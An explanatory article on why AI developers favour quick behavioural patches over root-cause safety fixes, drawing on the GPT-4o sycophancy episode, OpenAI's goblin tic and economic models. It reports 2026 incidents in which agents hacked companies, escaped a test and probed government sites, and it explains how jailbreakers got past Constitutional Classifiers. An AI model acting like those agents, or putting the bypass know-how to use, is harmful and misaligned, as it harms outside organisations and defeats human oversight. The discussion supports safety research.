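# Incentives for quick behavioural patches over root-cause safety fixes in AI models

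## Patches, root-cause fixes and safety debt

AI models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users, or an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) might cheat on the test meant to check its work. When this happens after release, the developer can apply a patch or fix the root cause. A *behavioural patch* suppresses the behaviour without removing its cause, for example by adding an instruction that forbids it or a filter that catches it. A *root-cause fix* changes the data, reward, task or environment that produced the behaviour, so that it stays away without a patch.

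Patches are usually much faster than root-cause fixes, mostly because of the way developers build a model. Some researchers worry that patches leave a growing backlog of unsolved problems, which these researchers call *safety debt*.

### How developers build a model, and where a fix can act

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In *pretraining*, the model learns from this material by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot of information but has had little training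 in how to be an assistant.

In *fine-tuning*, the next stage, the developer trains the base model on a smaller set of examples, typically good answers written by people or other models. *Reinforcement learning* follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The scores combine several reward signals, which might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The developer can also apply a *training penalty* at this stage, by withholding or subtracting reward when a monitor, often another model, detects misbehaviour.

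The trained model then goes into a product. The developer writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and often adds a *filter* (or classifier), a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Two other kinds of patch act on the trained model itself. *Model editing* changes a few weights to alter one fact or behaviour. *Activation steering* leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

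The earlier in this chain a fix acts, the more work the developer has to repeat, because each stage builds on the one before. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give figures for this in *Olmo 3*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' data and training logs. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their model with 32 billion weights, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and the later stages about nine. At rental prices the whole run would have cost $2.75 million. The run was quick because the team had already worked out its recipe on smaller models, and the 56 days include no time for substantial new research.

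In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

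| Where the fix acts | What changes | Time needed | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The material the model learns from | About 47 days for Olmo 3 32B, plus all the later stages | Only by going back to a model without the change |
| Fine-tuning examples | The answers the model learns to imitate | About 2 days for Olmo 3 32B, plus reinforcement learning | By going back to a saved copy |
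| Reward signals, including training penalties | Which answers training makes more likely | About 5 days for Olmo 3 32B; a later, longer run added 21 | By going back to a saved copy |
| Weights of the trained model (editing) | A few weights | Short, since it needs no new training run | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Activations (steering) | The numbers inside the model as it runs | Short, once the developer has a suitable vector | Yes, by no longer adding the vector |
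| System prompt | The standing instructions | Hours; a single night for GPT-4o | Yes, by deleting the lines |
| Filter | Which inputs and outputs get through | Short for an adjustment, longer for a new filter | Yes, by switching it off |
| Whole model (rollback) | An earlier version replaces the faulty one | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Yes, by redeploying the newer version |

These times cover only making the change. A root-cause fix first requires finding the cause, which can take longer than the training.

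### The goblin case

OpenAI's models once developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The habit did almost no harm, but it went through nearly every stage of the chain above, and OpenAI traced it step by step in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

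A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

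The system prompt explained part of this, since it asked for playful language. The rest came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI had not meant to reward the creatures, but they happened to accompany the style it wanted.

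That left a third of the goblins unexplained, the ones in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so its researchers tracked how often the creatures appeared during training both with the prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had transferred. OpenAI also describes a loop that can spread such a habit further: the reward makes the tic more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic still more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

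OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were plainly relevant to the user's request.

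Outsiders noticed the goblin line in Codex's system prompt before OpenAI explained it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reasoned that developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line. His post appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI more or less agreed in its own account, which includes a command for starting Codex without the goblin instructions.

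The line in the Codex prompt is a patch because it changed what users saw but not the model's weights. The change to the reward and the data is an attempt at a root-cause fix, and it could only help models trained afterwards.

### The trouble with "root cause"

People who study accidents mostly reject the idea, suggested by the phrase "root cause", that each failure has a single cause that an investigator will find by digging far enough. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, because an accident takes several faults at once. The engineering blog Kitchen Soap applied the point to software in *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), arguing that removing any one of the contributing causes would prevent the failure, but none of them would have brought it about alone.

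The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this description well. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and when some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, the company went with the good ratings from trial users. The root cause could arguably be the thumbs-up signal, the way the signals combined, the missing test or the decision to launch.

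What counts as the cause also depends on how one describes the failure. Removing the reward that favoured goblins is enough if the problem was only that the model kept mentioning them. But if the problem was that rewards for style teach models verbal tics, which reused data then spreads, the same process could later produce a different tic.

The distinction between patches and root-cause fixes is still useful, but it needs a practical test. The test is **whether the behaviour returns when the developer removes the patch or the setting changes**. The new setting might be a different personality, a different product, an unusual kind of request, or the next model that the developer trains by the same recipe. A fix can pass without reaching the one true cause, as long as it removes something the failure depended on.

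The Codex instruction is almost certainly not a lasting fix. OpenAI published no count of goblin mentions with the line deleted, but the joke in its command for deleting it only works if the goblins return. Retiring the Nerdy personality looked like a cure but also failed. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4, then rose again in GPT-5.5 because the habit no longer depended on the personality that had started it. Testing the repair of the reward and the data properly requires a model trained entirely after the repair, and OpenAI's goblin account gives no figures for one. The GPT-4o rollback is harder to classify. It removed the sycophancy without leaving a patch in place, but the behaviour would presumably have returned if OpenAI had trained the same update again with the same signals.

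A pass is always provisional, since nobody can try every setting. A failure is more informative: something that produces the behaviour is still there.

### Safety debt

If a patch leaves the cause in place, somebody may have to deal with it later. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, the programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work, provided that the team soon pays it back by rewriting the code. If it does not, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt", and the debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Software engineers now call the later work that a shortcut creates *technical debt*, and researchers have tried to measure it. Cunningham was defending the practice against the alternative of working out a whole program in detail before writing any of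 it, which he compared to paying in full up front.

Jane Cleland-Huang and Michael Vierhauser, software engineers at the University of Notre Dame, applied the idea to safety while building Dronology, a system that controls drones for emergency services. Early versions could fly several drones at once, but reliable collision avoidance proved much harder. To let field tests continue, the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes. In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (2018), Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called the unfinished safety work "safety debt", which they defined as "unfulfilled safety obligations" that arise when a team's priorities let it release a working system before the system meets its safety requirements. In another test, a new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle in the lowest position, and the drone fell 30 metres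 and broke. A lasting fix would be software that makes the drone hover during a handover. Until the team could work out how to build that, it trained operators to check the throttle.

Wallich and Douglas (2026) introduced the AI version of the term in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*. They define safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the approach it needs. The approach it needs depends on the safety claims its developer makes for it. The *principal* is the cost of closing a gap when it opens, and the *interest* is the growth of that cost over time. *Exposure* is the risk of harm while the gap stays open.

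The goblin tic illustrates these quantities, although no safety claim depended on it. In November 2025, the principal would have been the work of tracing one reward signal and removing it. By the following April, the tic was in the fine-tuning data and OpenAI had trained another model that had it. The extra work then needed to remove it was the interest. Exposure stayed close to zero throughout because stray mentions of goblins are harmless. With a model that gives dangerous medical advice, exposure could matter far more than principal or interest.

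Wallich and Douglas argue that safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. A team with messy code generally knows how to clean it up, whereas closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem. The harm falls largely on third parties, which weakens the developer's incentive to close the gap. Capabilities and uses also change unpredictably, so a measure that was good enough for one model can fall short for the next. Attackers, or AI systems themselves, may exploit a gap. The position paper also claims that this debt is accumulating rapidly in the most advanced systems, but that claim needs evidence. It proposes a register of "debt cards", which would at least make the gaps visible.

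Other researchers use the term "debt" more broadly. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt in AI systems, which they linked to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. Their types cover data, code, documentation and testing, so a badly documented dataset can count as debt regardless of what its owner has claimed about safety. Wallich and Douglas's definition is narrower in that respect, but wider in that it includes gaps that open only because the model has become more capable, without anyone taking a shortcut.

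Their definition also implies that a patch does not automatically create debt. The rule against overlapping routes was a good safety measure for field tests in which no routes overlapped. The debt needed to be addressed only if somebody wanted to claim that the drones could safely cross paths.

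## Why developers choose the patch first

The choice between patching a misbehaving model and looking for the cause depends partly on cost. Suppose a patch costs *a* now. It leaves the cause in place, so it also carries an expected later loss *L* from harm, repairs and lost business if the behaviour comes back. The developer bears only a share *s* of that loss, and users and strangers bear the rest. Because the loss lies in the future, it is also multiplied by a discount factor *d* below 1. A root-cause fix costs *b* and, in the simplest version, removes the later loss completely.

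The developer comes out ahead by patching whenever

*a* + *dsL* < *b*

Society as a whole bears the entire loss, so it would want the fix whenever

*a* + *dL* > *b*

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the calculation. If *a* = 1, *b* = 10, *L* = 20, *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8, patching costs the developer 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.8. The fix costs 10, so the developer patches. But patching costs society 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 17, so society would have been better off with the fix.

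| Change to the example | Developer's cost of patching | Society's cost of patching | Cost of the fix | Who prefers the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 17 | 10 | Society only |
| Future losses count in full (*d* = 1) | 7 | 21 | 10 | Society only |
| Developer bears 60% of the loss | 10.6 | 17 | 10 | Both |
| The expected loss doubles to 40 | 10.6 | 33 | 10 | Both |
| The fix costs 20 | 5.8 | 17 | 20 | Neither |

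In this example, a developer who gave future losses their full weight would still choose the patch, because others would bear 70% of those losses. The fix would be cheaper only if the developer's share rose above about 56%.

The calculation also suggests why temporary patches tend to stay. Once the developer has spent *a* on the patch, it chooses between paying 10 for the fix and bearing a discounted share of the loss, which comes to 4.8. It has even less reason to pay for the fix than before, although society still stands to lose 16.

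Sometimes, though, patching is the right decision. The fix might be too expensive for anyone, as in the last row, or it might not work. If the fix in the original example had only an even chance of success, its expected cost to society would be 10 plus half of 16, or 18, which is slightly more than the cost of patching. So a developer's preference for patches does not prove that its incentives are bad.

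### Effort follows what managers can measure

Release dates, benchmark scores, user ratings and the number of complaints shape what staff work on because managers can look them up, which in practice nobody at the company can do for *L*.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others hardly at all. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect what the test doesn't cover. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may do better to weaken the reward for the measured ones, or even pay a flat wage.

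The effect of a patch is usually easier to measure than that of a root-cause fix. A new filter can measurably reduce bad outputs within a day, while a developer who spends three months tracing a faulty reward signal may have nothing to show for most of that time. The same imbalance may have contributed to the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since trial users' ratings were easier to measure than expert testers' unease.

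### The capability trap

Even a team that wants to fix root causes may run out of time to do it. Repenning and Sterman called this the *capability trap*. Their 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explains how it happens, using more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and telecommunications.

Their model starts from the idea that output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay, because people have to find the cause of a problem and then test a solution. Without maintenance, capability slowly declines. The trap then closes in steps:

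1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press people to produce more.
2. People work longer hours. When they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training and the search for causes.
3. Output rises at once, since the skipped work frees up time and capability has not yet had time to fall.
4. Capability declines over the following months, and output falls with it.
5. The shortfall returns, larger than before, and managers apply more pressure.

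Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, with 30 spent on production and 10 on improvement, which is just enough to keep its capability steady at one unit an hour. It makes 30 units a week. If it stops all improvement work, output jumps to 40, but capability then shrinks by 5% a month. After six months the team makes about 29 units a week, fewer than at the start. Going back to the old schedule would first cut output to about 22, so the change would look like a mistake for a while, and a manager under pressure may well abandon it. Repenning and Sterman found the same two patterns in simulations of their own model. Working harder made things better before it made them worse, and working on improvement did the reverse.

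Managers do not necessarily learn from experience to avoid this. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by quietly dropping improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When capability drops months later, the drop is hard to connect to its cause.

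Companies then reinforce the habit by promoting people who rescue projects in trouble, and those people go on to favor others like themselves. An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened", which became the title of their paper. Staff also learn to keep quiet. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects, hoping somebody else's would come out first.

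If the people who respond to each new incident are also the people who could trace its cause, every quick patch takes time from the search, and the incidents that the search would have prevented keep happening. A company can avoid this trap by giving the two jobs to different people, provided that it does not pull the second group off its work during a crisis. The case studies support the individual steps of the trap well, but the simulations model a hypothetical process and cannot show how common it is. Applying it to AI is an analogy.

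### Workarounds in hospitals

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals making this choice as small problems came up in their work. Over 239 hours, the nurses ran into 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were what Tucker and Edmondson called problems, meaning that something the nurse needed was missing, broken, late or wrong.

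For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she walked to another unit and took several sets for herself and her colleagues, which presumably left that unit short. Nurses at other hospitals said they sometimes had missing linen sent over by taxi.

Nurses acted on the cause in only 7% of cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted simply telling somebody about the problem. In one of these cases, a nurse received a sleeping two-year-old in a specialised intensive-care bed that should have stayed in the other unit. She sent the bed back and rang that unit's manager to prevent it from happening again, beginning by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble. Repairs were rarer still. According to ISMP's patient-safety article *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*,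 just one instance in a related 2001 paper by Tucker and colleagues led to a system change that made the problem less likely to recur.

Most of the problems were technically simple and the nurses cared a great deal about their patients, so Tucker and Edmondson rejected difficulty and laziness as explanations. The nurses had little spare time, and seven of the nine who discussed the point in interviews said they found it gratifying to get around an obstacle. Yet coping with preventable failures took up an average of 33 minutes of each nurse's eight-hour shift.

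The calculation at the start of this section fits these nurses quite well. Fetching linen from the next unit takes a few minutes, while finding out why it runs out would take longer and mostly benefit nurses on other shifts. The workarounds also hid the problem from the people who could have solved it, since nurses rarely told the department responsible.

Tucker and Edmondson deliberately looked for hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, except for the first, a small community hospital that accounted for about a third of the observation time. Ordinary hospitals might do worse. A more serious weakness in the comparison with AI is that a nurse with a patient waiting cannot redesign the supply system, whereas an AI company employs people who could do the equivalent. But AI companies also face harder problems than missing linen. If skilled people leave even simple causes alone, difficult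 ones are unlikely to get more attention unless it is somebody's job to pursue them.

### Who gets credit for prevention?

Outsiders can reinforce the preference for quick responses. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how American voters reacted to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. They used county-level results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. Their statistical model accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so it compared changes in spending within a county with changes in its vote.

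Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

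Voters seem to have rewarded help that reached them personally, which short-sightedness alone would not explain. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into direct payments to individuals and collective spending such as debris removal, only the direct payments won votes. Even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no votes, which counts against the idea that the credit merely went to a later president.

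That may be the more useful comparison for AI. A user who complains about a flattering chatbot notices when a better one arrives the next day, but a user who never meets a dangerous behaviour, because the developer removed its cause two models earlier, doesn't know to give the developer credit. Customers differ from voters, though, and some business customers look closely at safety. Healy and Malhotra's $15 is also an average over past projects, so the next project might return less.

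### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

All of this suggests that AI developers will tend to patch first. The public record from 2025 and 2026 is largely consistent with this, but it contains much more evidence of what companies did than of why they did it.

Releases have come faster than some investigations. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, had released GPT-5.4 by mid-March 2026, and was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July. It began training GPT-5.5 before it had traced the cause of the goblins. This does not show that OpenAI knowingly pressed ahead with a serious fault, because the goblins were too minor to justify delaying a major training run.

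It is harder to establish how much time companies allow for safety testing than to identify gaps in the testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models used inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also suspected that published tests do not reflect how the companies use their models. He thought weak internal safeguards were potentially a factor in recent incidents, but did not point to a specific case.

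Companies have acknowledged some gaps in their safeguards. The Claude models that hacked three companies during tests were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. OpenAI had also left safeguards off in the July 2026 test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, before then, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

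These incidents also make the share *s* more concrete, because the harm reached people who had no part in the tests. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the July incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI had first said, including customers of other AI infrastructure services. In September, OpenAI warned federal agencies about agents that had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents posted freely available Securities and Exchange Commission material elsewhere on the internet. Agencies and companies had to investigate, even where the direct damage was small.

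It is unclear from the record whether the companies skimped on safeguards to save time and money. In 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a different reason. He said the company already had tools that could detect what its models intended to do, but had not applied them to the July test because it underestimated the model. The missing classifiers also have an innocent explanation, since they block hacking and the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack.

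Mistaken beliefs can produce the same behaviour as bad incentives. Hochberg (2026) suggested in *Fixed or just hidden?* that developers who rely on patches may assume that failures are rare, specific to one model or too costly to prevent, or that a patch removes the cause. In the calculation, a developer who underestimates *L* and one who bears only a small share of it will both patch. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what the company expected when it chose the patch.

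### The training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026, which is the strongest evidence that haste alone does not explain why developers choose the patch first. After the July incident, OpenAI immediately halted the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work in stages under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, when OpenAI described these measures, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

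OpenAI said that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, an expense that lasts as long as the monitoring does. Outside experts put the investigation's computing bill at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than the $2.75 million it would have cost to rent the chips for the entire Olmo 3 training run. This suggests that finding out what went wrong can make up a large part of *b*.

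Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had also been moving product engineers, about 150 in all, to security work since April, before the incidents it disclosed in July. In late September, OpenAI paused training again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

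Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August slowdown a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is plausible, because a company that cared only about its next release would be unlikely to put its largest training run on hold.

A visible failure also changes the developer's calculation. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a second embarrassing break-in could have seriously damaged their standing with investors, customers and lawmakers. In the terms used above, publicity raises *s*. It may also correct a low estimate of *L*, as Pachocki's explanation suggests. A rule OpenAI had written in advance was probably another reason it slowed down. On August 7 it determined that Astra, an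 unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which requires safeguards at that level during development, before any release.

The companies used much of the pauses to work on containment. OpenAI's most detailed changes isolate its models from the internet and from one another, monitor their actions, and alert staff who can stop them. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. These measures limit the damage from a behaviour without removing its cause, although OpenAI also said it was improving the reward signals used in training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

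Competition helps explain why a company might stop there. Each week of delay gives customers another reason to try a rival's model, and any lost business belongs in *b* along with the engineers and the chips. In an open letter that summer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. If every company had to slow down, a careful one would lose fewer customers while it worked on a root-cause fix, so the fix would cost it less.

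## System prompts and filters

The quickest patches don't change the trained model. A system prompt changes the model's input, and a filter blocks some inputs or outputs.

### How an instruction acts on a request

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats the calculation. The developer's software places the system prompt before the user's message, so its instructions are part of the input for every token of the answer.

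Let *x* be the user's message, *y* a possible answer, *s* the instruction and *θ* the model's weights. Without the instruction, the probability of the answer is

*p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

and with the instruction it is

*p*(*y* | *s*, *x*; *θ*)

The weights *θ* are the same with or without the system prompt *s*, since only training or editing changes them. If the developer deletes *s*, the old probabilities come back, and so does the old behaviour.

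An instruction in the system prompt can also fail while it is still in place. It works because training has taught the model to follow instructions, and it only makes some answers less likely. The user's message and the earlier conversation influence the model too, and they can make those answers more likely again.

### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 by changing the system prompt, the night before it began rolling the update back. It said the new prompt was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode. Neither that post nor OpenAI's second one gives a figure for how much flattery the prompt removed.

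The rollback gave OpenAI time to look for causes. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it suspected the combination of changes, including the reward signal based on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

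OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it used their feedback, and adjust its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. These changes would be attempts at a root-cause fix, but both posts appeared within days of the rollback, so they contain plans and no results.

The changes to testing were more concrete. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process, and it now promised to add one. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user ratings were good. Better tests make a sycophantic model less likely to reach users, but they don't stop training from producing one.

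### Learned prefixes

A developer who writes an instruction has to guess which words will work. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) instead used training to find a prefix for the user's input. A model turns each token into a vector before processing it. Their "safety policy patch" adds 50 vectors before those of the user's input, and these need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the added vectors, not the model's weights. A vendor could send such a patch to customers between major releases.

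The method needs a second model that is already safer. Training first adjusts the vectors so that the patched model imitates the safer model's answers. It then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the original, and makes the safer model's answer more likely relative to the other.

For Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with about 7 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries. The patch's 50 vectors therefore contain 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size. Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA, a common technique that trains small matrices inside the model's layers.

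| Method | Trained numbers | Training time | Extra computing when the model runs | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |
| Small LoRA | 2.5 million | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Larger LoRA | 40 million | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |

In toxicity tests on small models, a plain written instruction to generate safe responses brought only marginal gains. This is a reason not to rely on one line in a system prompt, although larger models tend to follow instructions better.

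Patches for different problems also interfered with one another. In a separate test, a patch for toxicity reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When the researchers averaged it with a patch for gender bias, the rate returned to 100%. Stacking the second patch on the first gave 83%. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, while repeating some of the toxicity examples, worked best, at 58%. A developer who adds a patch after each incident would therefore have to keep retesting the old ones.

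The patch's most important limit is probably that it needs a safer model, so somebody must already have solved the problem elsewhere. Spreading that solution to models that lack it could help customers who run their own copy of an old model. It is less useful for a service like ChatGPT, where the developer can replace the model itself. Arif and colleagues assumed that vendors release major versions once or twice a year, but OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in about four months.

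### How a filter acts on a request

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. They train two classifiers on the resulting collection.

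A request then goes through these steps:

1. The input classifier reads the whole request, and the system refuses if it detects forbidden content.
2. Otherwise, Claude begins to write an answer.
3. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
4. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The filter doesn't change Claude's weights, so Claude would finish the answer if the filter were switched off. The developer's main decision is where to set the threshold, because a lower one blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions.

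### How well the filters worked

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. But it was hard to get past. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

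A later version was much more practical. In an automated test, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts by itself and over 95% with the filters. The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. But that version covered only chemical weapons, and the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers applied it to the prototype's wider range of weapons.

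The filters also stopped far more attacks than safety training did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against a safety-trained one. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, and then four people got it to answer all eight of the challenge's questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. The attackers had some help, because an automatic grader told them when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the filters during the demonstration, although it could do so in normal use.

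Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a more general weakness. The output classifier read each answer without the question, so attackers could get it to miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, that check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activations that Claude computes anyway. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

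*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Only about 5.5% of traffic needed the second stage. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it passes suspicious exchanges to that stage instead of refusing them itself.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
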